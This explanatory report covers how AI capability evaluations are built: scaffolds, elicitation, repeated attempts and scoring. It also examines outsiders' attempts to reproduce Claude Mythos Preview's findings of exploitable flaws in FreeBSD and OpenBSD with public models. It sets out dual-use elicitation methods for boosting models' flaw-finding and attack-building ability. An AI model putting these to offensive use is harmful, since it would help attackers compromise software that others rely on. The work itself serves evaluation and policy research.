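# Which parts of an AI capability evaluation are hard to rediscover

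## The parts of a capability evaluation and what it means to rediscover one

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, independent groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these evaluations before a model is released. Many test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, and companies cite the results when they argue that a model is safe to release. Two other kinds of test are separate from capability evaluations: propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and safeguard tests, in which evaluators try to get past a model's refusals.

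The public mostly sees an evaluation's headline result, which is a score or a statement that the model can do some particular thing. To produce it, the evaluators needed know-how, meaning methods, software, data and judgement. Outsiders who can query the model may confirm the result quickly, even where the know-how took the evaluators months to develop. Some parts of this know-how are harder to rediscover than others.

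### One evaluation from start to finish

*Tasks*, a page of the documentation for AISI's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, describes an evaluation as having at least a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the problems, the solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer determines whether the answer counts. Users can swap the solver with a single command-line option, for example to replace a bare loop with an agent that gets three or five attempts, but no such option exists for the scorer.

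Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into small computer networks. They first specify the model's exact version, its settings, whether its safeguards are on, and which company serves it. The company matters because different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by ten governments' AI testing bodies.

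Then they need a task set. Security experts build 400 practice networks and hide a string of characters in each one, where only a successful intruder could read it. They record the strings as the answers and have human professionals try some of the tasks for comparison. They keep the set private because a model trained on the tasks would score misleadingly well, a problem called contamination.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators wrap it in an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on an isolated machine, returns the output and repeats. Someone has to decide what the model sees at each step, which tools it can call, how the software reads the model's replies, when to retry, how to summarise a long history and when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats each of these decisions as affecting the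 score.

The next part is elicitation, the work done after training to make a model show the most it can do. It includes better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts, several copies of the model that criticise one another, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further for the task. The scaffold is also a means of elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to explore on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the set and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It considers tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Of the 400 networks, evaluators might hold back 100 until the end.

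Scoring a single attempt is simple here because the model either produced the hidden string or did not. To get a headline result, the evaluators must also choose how many attempts to allow and how to combine their results.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, put the whole chain into one expression. For a model m, the score is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

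where D is the dataset, P the prompts built from it, I the procedure that runs the model, E the extraction and marking of answers, and A the rule that combines the marks. A change at any stage can move S while m stays the same. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and found single choices worth more than 80 percentage points. One benchmark's software stopped the model at its first line break. The model Qwen3.6 broke a line while still reasoning, so the software recorded empty answers, and repairing this recovered 85.9 points.

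Multiple-choice scores can also depend heavily on the test setup. In an experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-14B scored 75.80% or 21.10% on the same general-knowledge questions with the same weights, depending on the prompt format and the method of reading off the answer. The lower score is near chance because the scoring method relied on the model's next output being an answer letter, but in the chat format it wasn't.

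### Three scores for one model

Now let three teams test one model on the 100 sealed networks. None of them makes a mistake.

| Team | Scaffold | Attempts per task | A task counts as solved if | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bare command line | 1 | the attempt succeeds | 20% |
| B | planning, notes, recovery from errors | 1 | the attempt succeeds | 45% |
| C | same as team B | 10 | any attempt succeeds | 60% |

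The 25 points between A and B come from the scaffold, since nothing else differs. The 15 points between B and C come from the extra attempts and the rule for counting them. Suppose that with team B's scaffold the model always solves 30 of the tasks, solves another 30 on half its attempts, and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per task, it solves 30 + 15 = 45 on average. With ten attempts per task and any success counting, it solves 30 + 30 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) on average, which is just under 60. If team C had averaged its ten attempts, it would have reported 45% again. If it had required success on more than half of them, it would have reported about 41%.

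Team C can check its 15 points without rerunning the model by counting only the first attempts in its logs. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring, and it isolates the effect of a late stage of the chain exactly. Checking the scaffold's 25 points requires new runs. The split also depends on the order of the changes, because ten attempts with team A's bare command line might have added far more than 15 points, or hardly any.

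The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score with little elicitation and its score with strong elicitation, here 20% and 60%. Real gaps can be wider. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a benchmark's original set-up, 71% with a new scaffold and a single attempt, and 100% with several attempts. Recent models still show the effect. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports differences of up to 28 points from the scaffold alone.

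Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to draw it out. Team A's 20% and team C's 60% are therefore compatible, and only team C's result is much use for estimating what a determined user could get from the model.

The two increases required very different amounts of know-how. Suppose team B's scaffold took two engineers two months to build. Team C changed one setting and spent about ten times as much on computing, which most competent outsiders would think to do within a day.

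### What an evaluation can give away

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have had to consider which of these parts would help someone with bad intentions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of potentially hazardous information: results, evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models.

A result can do harm by showing that something is possible. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be made at all. A dataset is hazardous because others could fine-tune their own models on it. Elicitation techniques, in which they include prompt engineering and fine-tuning, could help a bad actor draw the same abilities out of similar models. They ask evaluators to be careful about sharing these techniques, especially those that took "creativity,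 expert knowledge, or time-consuming experimentation" to produce.

For trained models, they distinguish between following an off-the-shelf method, such as fine-tuning an existing model in the usual way, and producing the dangerous ability through original work that an academic conference could accept as a research contribution. They compare this original work to "gain-of-function" research in virology, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and suggest that it may need very high security.

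In the invented example, team C's 60% is a result, the 400 networks are a dataset, and the scaffold and the ten attempts are elicitation techniques. No team trained a model. The 2023 list has no separate entry for scaffolds, but they fit best beside clever prompts because they serve the same purpose. The off-the-shelf test also works well here. Team C's ten attempts count as off the shelf, while team B's work does not if the scaffold contains a new idea.

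Both pieces of advice use the first group's effort to estimate the next group's. That is a sensible guess, but it is probably too high, because a second group already knows that the target can be reached and can skip any dead ends the published result rules out.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, advises evaluators to withhold safety-critical datasets and adversarial findings, much as Shevlane and colleagues do, and also any test set at risk of contamination. This would include a set of harmless arithmetic problems, because a leaked test set no longer works as a measure, even if nobody learns anything dangerous from it. This loss is one reason evaluators argue over how much to publish.

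### Three questions inside "rediscovery"

Rediscovery has been studied for longer in computer security. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the word to mean two independent parties finding the same software flaw, or a functionally identical one. They found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% among more than 2,600 recorded flaws. They corrected an earlier version of the count because it included several reports by one person and duplicates that Google's testing software had generated, which were not independent.

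For capability evaluations, rediscovery means that an outside group reaches the same result or method without receiving it from the group that had it first. This is more complicated than rediscovering a software flaw, which is already in the code for anyone to find, because people build scaffolds and prompts, and many different ones might work. So it helps to distinguish whether outsiders can reproduce the result, whether they can find the same method, and whether they can find a substitute that works as well.

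Reproducing the result can mean getting the same score or confirming the same ability, and confirming the ability is much easier. An outsider needs team C's tasks, its counting rule and a scaffold about as good to get 60% on the same test, but needs only one clear success on a comparable network to confirm that the model can break into small networks.

Results can be hard to reproduce even from a full written description. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a 2019 attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. They also cite an attempt to run the code of 601 computer-systems papers, which worked for 32.3% when time was short and the authors were out of reach, and for 54.0% with ample time and the authors' help. They distinguish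 several grades of checking, from re-running the original code to testing the same hypothesis with a new design. In all of them the checkers know what the original study did, whereas rediscovery often starts with less information, perhaps a model's name and a percentage.

Finding the same method is a much narrower achievement. Outsiders would think of allowing ten attempts almost immediately, but they would almost never write the same scaffold as team B. The exact method also wouldn't always be worth having. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks, so a scaffold tuned to one model may work poorly on its successor.

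For anyone worried about misuse, a working substitute matters more than an exact copy, because an attacker has no reason to care whose scaffold they use. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) similarly weigh what a publication is worth to defenders by considering how easily the defenders could have reached the insight, "or a similarly good one", by themselves. They also describe how OpenAI withheld the trained weights of its larger GPT-2 language models in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version of their own without access to OpenAI's weights.

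"Works as well" needs conditions. An outsider's crude scaffold might match team C's 60% by taking a hundred attempts per task instead of ten, at ten times the cost. Another might match it on these 100 networks but do worse on the next 100. A fair comparison uses the same model, kind of task and budget.

### The secrecy lead

The secrecy lead is the time between one group having a method and outsiders having it or an equally good substitute. If H is the date on which the holder has the method, M the date on which outsiders find the same method, S the date on which they find an equal substitute, and D the date on which the method leaks or its holder publishes it, then

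secrecy lead = min(M, S, D) − H

Team B's lead from a scaffold lasts until someone else writes the same scaffold, an equally good one appears, or team B publishes its own, whichever comes first. If nobody ever rewrites it, but an equally good one appears after five months and team B publishes after twelve, the lead is five months, however original the scaffold was.

Measuring the lead is harder than defining it. Herr and colleagues could measure the time between the first report of a flaw and later reports of the same one, and for Android and Chrome more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month. Evaluators have no comparable record. A group may use a method for months before mentioning it, so a lead computed from publication dates can be too short. It can also be too long, because outsiders may have an equivalent method and not tell anyone.

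The lead from a secret scaffold also depends on who the outsiders are. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The lead might be a matter of weeks over a rival laboratory, but over people in that zone it could last until somebody else publishes.

### Why access to the model matters

Outsiders who can query a model can check results about it, because they have the same model that the evaluators tested. How much they can check depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets people query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities of the model's next words. White-box access opens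 everything and permits fine-tuning. Black-box access would be enough to repeat the work of teams A, B and C. A test that uses answer probabilities needs grey-box access, and someone repeating a fine-tuning recipe must be able to train the model. Everyone has white-box access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

Paying customers of a hosted model face other obstacles. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on the public version can hide what the model is able to do, that query limits can leave too small a sample, and that replication needs continued access to a model after its successor has replaced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reporting standard for evaluations, concedes that even a highly detailed report may not permit replication if the scaffold or the tests are private. Outsiders can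 still build their own scaffold and tasks and test the ability directly, unless the model is unreleased and they have no special access to it.

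## Reproducing a published result: the Claude Mythos vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software first. Outsiders began trying to reproduce the result that month, though almost none of them could use the model.

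Security companies and researchers responded by looking for the same flaws with models that anyone could buy or download. Their tests could show whether those models were a working substitute for Mythos, and so how much time the restriction was likely to gain, but they could not confirm what Mythos itself could do.

### What Anthropic published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold. Mythos ran inside Anthropic's coding agent on an isolated machine that held the target program, with a paragraph of instructions essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. Separate copies then searched the files, starting with the highest rated, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

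A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. In the main example, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and built a working attack on it with no human help after the first request.

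Anthropic withheld most of its evidence because software makers had not yet repaired over 99% of the flaws. Outsiders therefore had a handful of repaired cases to work with, and they could try to recover the result at three levels:

- Recognition: spotting a flaw in a piece of code that somebody else has picked out.
- Search: finding the flaw in a whole codebase, where almost all of the code is harmless.
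- Attack: turning the flaw into a working attack.

### Recognising a flaw when shown where to look

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, published a test within days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE extracted the flawed function from the FreeBSD code, added some context about what it did and which data came from the network, and asked eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess it. Each model got a single call and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for).

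The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full reasoning behind it, and Kimi K2 recovered part. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Then a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. On 9 April AISLE tested both versions, and six models completed three runs on each. All 18 runs on the flawed code reported the flaw, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Models that report a flaw in nearly any code would also have scored eight out of eight, so the original result is much weaker evidence than it first seemed.

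False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them is flawed. If a model flags the flawed function and two in three of the harmless ones, 666 of its 667 reports are false. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which are hard to clear because they are almost identical to the flawed originals. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in another small model. The model scored a flawed function above a harmless one 73% of the time, but above the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

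### Finding it in a file, then in a codebase

Several teams made the task harder by giving the model a whole file, often thousands of lines long. This version falls between recognition and search, since the model doesn't have to find the file but must find the vulnerable code within it.

Vidoc Security, another company that sells a security product, published *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) a week after the announcement. Vidoc ran two publicly available models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the open-source coding agent opencode. The model split the chosen file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the code. Each model found the FreeBSD flaw, and another in the cryptography library Botan, in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both got only partial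 results on flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL. Vidoc graded its own runs and did not report the number of false alarms.

The splitting step seems to have mattered a lot. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners, gave five models whole files and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times each. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight runs, although it had succeeded in all three runs of Vidoc's workflow. Stricter grading may explain some of that gap. When Semgrep supplied only the flawed function, Opus 4.6 named all three conditions behind the flaw in one run and two of them in the other seven.

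The most controlled test gave the least encouraging result. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos or that matched the company's public statements. Each model got the right file, without hints or internet access, and had three attempts per flaw. Six of the 54 attempts identified the target flaw, five by GPT-5.5 and one by a Claude model. Kimi K2 found none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of a Claude Opus 4 version from May 2025, so its result is poor evidence about newer Claude models.

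Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, and no model found the OpenBSD one. The models reported 53 candidate flaws, which were usually plausible and in the right file but were not the flaws Anthropic had found. David and Gervais stress that they tested one fixed scaffold with a small budget, while Anthropic ran many more attempts.

Later systems did better on particular cases. The agent in *Code-Augur* (2026), running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos.

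For the search itself, AISLE built a deliberately crude scanner and released it as open source. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a program of about 1,700 lines that sends each file separately to a cheap model. One call writes a briefing on the file, another looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review filter the findings. Across six models, the scanner found the flagship FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file containing it, and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. So the review rounds removed nearly all of the false alarms about this flaw, but also caused some misses.

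AISLE then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and staff used coding assistants to examine the 30 or 40 that ranked highest. Some were real and new. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug within days, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. This counts as search, although the flaws were different from the ones Mythos had found.

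Fort argues that testing the scanner on one file is enough for the flagship flaw, because the scanner treats each file independently and would give the same result for that file in any folder. This is true of the chance of detecting the flaw, but every extra file adds false alarms.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security researcher who sells a course on such methods, independently tested AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both full runs left the flaw out of their final findings. Runs on the flawed file alone found it 17 out of 17 times with one model and 11 out of 14 times with the other. Of the 30 findings one full run reported, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw cut the 30 findings to 5. When the researcher fed in the real flaw separately, this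 stage kept it every time.

### Building a working attack

AISLE gave the models facts about the system's defences and asked how they would approach an attack. Several produced plausible plans, which nobody ran. None of the models came up with the step that had made Mythos's attack work, and Fort concedes that this kind of invention may be what separates Mythos from cheaper models. Neither AISLE nor Vidoc tried to build an attack.

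One outside group succeeded before the announcement. FreeBSD published its repair on 26 March. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on a critic's blog, the security firm Calif used Claude on 29 March to build two functioning attacks in about four hours of working time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an outside firm had done this with Opus 4.6, but say that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos did not.

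Anthropic's comparison suggests how much that guidance helped. Anthropic asked both models to attack known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181 working attacks.

AISI did have access to Mythos and could test this ability on its own tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

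| Test | What the models received | Level reached | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single calls | one function, with context | recognition | not stated |
| Vidoc Security | one file, which the model split up | search within a file | under $30 per file |
| David and Gervais | one or two files, no hints | search within a file, for two of six flaws | about $152 for 54 attempts |
| Fort, open scanner | one file for the flagship flaw, the whole kernel for new ones | search, for new flaws only | under $100 for all scans and tests |
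| clearbluejar | about 50 files | search within a file; both full runs missed | about $12 |
| Calif, as flyingpenguin tells it | a published flaw and its repair | attack, with human guidance | about four hours of work |

### What the hints were worth

All the outsiders who looked for a known flaw started with knowledge from Anthropic's work. They knew that FreeBSD and OpenBSD contained serious flaws that a language model could find, and they knew from the public patches which file and function to examine.

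Semgrep's tests roughly show how much it helps to know which function contains the flaw. The three commercial models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 runs when given the whole FreeBSD file, and identified the nature of the flaw in all 24 runs when given only the function. Anthropic's costs also suggest that knowing where to look helps. The successful OpenBSD run cost only a few thousandths of the total budget, and most of the rest paid for searching elsewhere, though those searches also produced the other findings.

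AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw went further and pointed the models to the mechanism behind it. Semgrep objects that this gives the answer away. It compares the exercise to companies rushing to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a famous 2014 flaw, after it was widely known.

A hint about a flaw's location is easier to replace than a hint about its mechanism. A scaffold can narrow down the location by itself, as Vidoc's chunking did, and Anthropic described its own file-by-file method on the day of the announcement. Outsiders could have copied that part of the know-how in days even if nobody had told them where the flaws were. A hint about the mechanism replaces the analysis itself, which a scaffold cannot easily supply unless the model is already good enough to do it.

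### AISLE's claim and its critics

Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that a lasting advantage comes from targeting, checking, triage and the trust of software maintainers. He argued that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic sells the models, and Vidoc and Semgrep sell security products, so few participants in the argument were disinterested.

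A penetration tester, someone paid to test systems by breaking into them, set out the main objections in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. AISLE's models had hints, they built no working attack, and the flaw that all eight recognised was a textbook case that resembled many examples in their training data. The essay also points out that the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's test when he called Mythos marketing hype, appears to advise AISLE. But its account of Semgrep's results is too harsh. It claims that the models mostly failed even when given the right function, which fits the OpenBSD flaw much better than the FreeBSD one.

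Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that the public saw a "highlight reel" and had no way to know how often Mythos flagged harmless code. This complaint about missing evidence doesn't depend on AISLE.

The programmer antirez raised a different objection after trying the OpenBSD flaw on weak models. He found that they named suspicious features of the code without understanding how these combined into a flaw. Similarly, in one of Semgrep's runs, DeepSeek R1 listed all three conditions behind the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe. Antirez thinks more attempts would not help, because repeated runs of one model eventually turn up everything it can find. Still, Opus 4.6 found the flaw using Vidoc's workflow, so finding it did not require an ability unique to Mythos.

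Fort had already accepted some of this. In his first post, he calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and the open scanner was his response to the complaint about hints. He also admits that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. Outsiders cannot download that system, so although a crude version of AISLE's know-how is easy to reproduce, the more valuable know-how behind the full system may not be.

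Fort's later reply, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, limits the claim to finding flaws, not building attacks. He counts three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic, and five for AISLE to Anthropic's one in OpenSSL's April release. These counts depend on where each company chose to look and how much it spent, and they leave out most of Anthropic's findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 projects, of which only 88 had become public advisories.

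One of Fort's cases is more informative than the totals. AISLE had independently found and reported Anthropic's single credited OpenSSL flaw 63 days earlier. This is rediscovery in the strict sense, and it suggests that a good scaffold around publicly available models could have found at least some of what Anthropic found.

In November 2026, De Wachter and colleagues reported further support from a system that also searched without a frontier model. The search covered more than 4,000 projects and led to 187 confirmed flaws. Conventional code analysis chose candidate functions, a small model ranked them, and stronger AI agents and human reviewers verified them. The small model's contribution was modest. In a test on 75 known flaws, it placed the right function among a project's top 25 candidates in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as a random order. De Wachter and colleagues interpret the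 result as evidence that the scaffold's design matters more than the model's size, but they did not compare models of different sizes.

According to Anthropic, though, Mythos needed only a paragraph of instructions and a ranked list of files, and engineers with no security training asked for attacks in the evening and had them by morning. AISLE's scanner needed prompts tuned to particular kinds of flaw, repeated review, and a large amount of code just to read the cheap model's badly formatted answers. Scaffolding can make up for a weaker model in finding flaws, but somebody has to build it, and a better model needs less of it.

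### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and reaches different conclusions at different levels. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build attacks, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos and partly because models were already scoring close to the maximum on several benchmarks. Harder benchmarks for building attacks appeared that spring, and Anthropic reported that Mythos led on those as well.

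Epoch AI found the gain in finding flaws much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When Mythos scanned curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, only one of the five flaws it reported was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* is consistent with this for one class of web flaw. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found, although Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others.

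The advantage Epoch AI does see in finding flaws is fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both save human work, which had become the bottleneck. By late May, outside firms had checked only 1,900 of Anthropic's 23,019 candidate flaws, and had confirmed 1,726 of them.

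## Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Anthropic found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw with a paragraph of instructions, a ranked list of files and about a thousand runs. Anyone who can use a model can write instructions and pay for more runs, so this kind of elicitation should be the easiest part of an evaluation to rediscover. It includes putting worked examples in the prompt, prompting for step-by-step reasoning, providing ordinary tools such as a command line, allowing more tokens, and sampling several answers and choosing the best. These techniques need no elaborate software and usually no further training. GPT-3 was the first model that step-by-step reasoning worked on. Hobbyists found the technique within about two months of the model's publication, but it took another year and a half to become widely known among researchers.

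### Better prompts, tools and budgets

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so an evaluator can put a few solved problems before the test problem. This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples is called zero-shot. The examples may teach the model something, but often they only clarify the task and what an answer should look like, which a better-worded prompt can also do.

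Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, compared prompts for French-to-English translation with GPT-3, which OpenAI had published the year before. On a mid-sized version of the model, OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 22.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A prompt with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. That was also higher than the 27.9 they got when they reran OpenAI's prompt with ten examples, although on a smaller version the ten-example prompt scored slightly higher. Adding one example to the colon prompt cut its score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as an earlier part of the same story.

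Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight arithmetic problems in the prompt, each with its working and answer. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a benchmark of school-level word problems. When models instead wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra tokens but no reasoning, they scored about the same as with an ordinary prompt. The same was true when they gave their reasoning after the answer. The gain seems to come from writing out intermediate steps that the model can then use to reach its answer.

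*NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, explains the gain with a simplified example. If a problem has five steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59% of such problems. At 99% per step, it solves 95%. Breaking a problem into easier steps can therefore raise the score a lot even if each step improves only a little.

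Some prompts are much more fragile than others. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on a classification task from 54.3% to 93.4%. Their own technique was more robust. Three people each wrote the reasoning in their own style, and every version beat the ordinary prompt by a large margin. An outsider who had only heard of the idea would probably have got it to work on the first or second try. With fragile prompts, much of the know-how is knowing what fails, and AISI asks its researchers to report negative results internally so that colleagues don't repeat them.

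Outsiders can easily guess that tools and larger token budgets would help a model, and then mainly need to pay for them. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, a command line lets the model run its code and read the error message, and a larger token budget lets it continue after a failed approach.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

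1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90%. If the chance is 1%, reaching 90% takes 230 attempts. With a cheap model and a short task, that many attempts may cost very little, so people who keep trying can use an ability that looks negligible on one attempt.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it on an average score exaggerates the gain. For the invented team with 100 sealed networks, putting the single-attempt score of 45% into the formula gives 99.7% after ten attempts, when the actual figure is just under 60%. To predict the effect of more attempts, evaluators need the success rate on each task, which a headline result does not include.

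A second overstatement comes from the words "at least one", because ten attempts help only if somebody can tell which of them succeeded. On the sealed networks, the hidden string identifies the successful attempts. In most practical work, the user receives ten different answers and has to choose one, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to p.

An imperfect checker gives something in between. Suppose p is 10%, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts about 9 of the 10 correct ones and about 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so a user who picks one of the accepted answers is right half the time. Ten attempts with this checker give a success rate of about 43%, compared with 65% from the formula, and no number of attempts will raise it above 50%. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling would rise to about 91%.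 Past a certain point, spending money on a better checker helps far more than spending it on more attempts.

Voting among the answers requires no checker, but its accuracy depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with a small share of the votes. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over eleven attempts is right only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

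Repeated attempts are easy to rediscover in some fields and nearly useless in others, depending on how hard it is to check an answer. Where software can test the answer, as in much of programming and hacking, the technique takes no know-how. Where only an expert or a laboratory experiment can test it, checking is the hard part. The technique also requires that failed attempts have no consequences. An intruder on a defended network might be caught on the first failure, so the score for a single attempt is more relevant there.

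### Gains measured as training compute

A gain of ten points on a maths test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points in translation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score using a technique, and an estimated C′ of training computing would be needed to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C.

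One of their cases compares two sizes of GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The version with 6.7 billion parameters and a few examples in its prompt outscored the version with 175 billion parameters and no examples. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and adding the examples helped more than multiplying training compute by 175/6.7, or about 26. The exact gain is unknown because nobody had trained a model just large enough to match the smaller one's score without examples.

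| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on some other tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on several tests, less on others | none | up to 10 times |
| Training to use simple tools | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions, none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
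| A trained checker choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on cleaned science texts, then a vote | over 2,000 on two maths benchmarks, over 6 on two science ones | about 10% | over 16 or 64 times |

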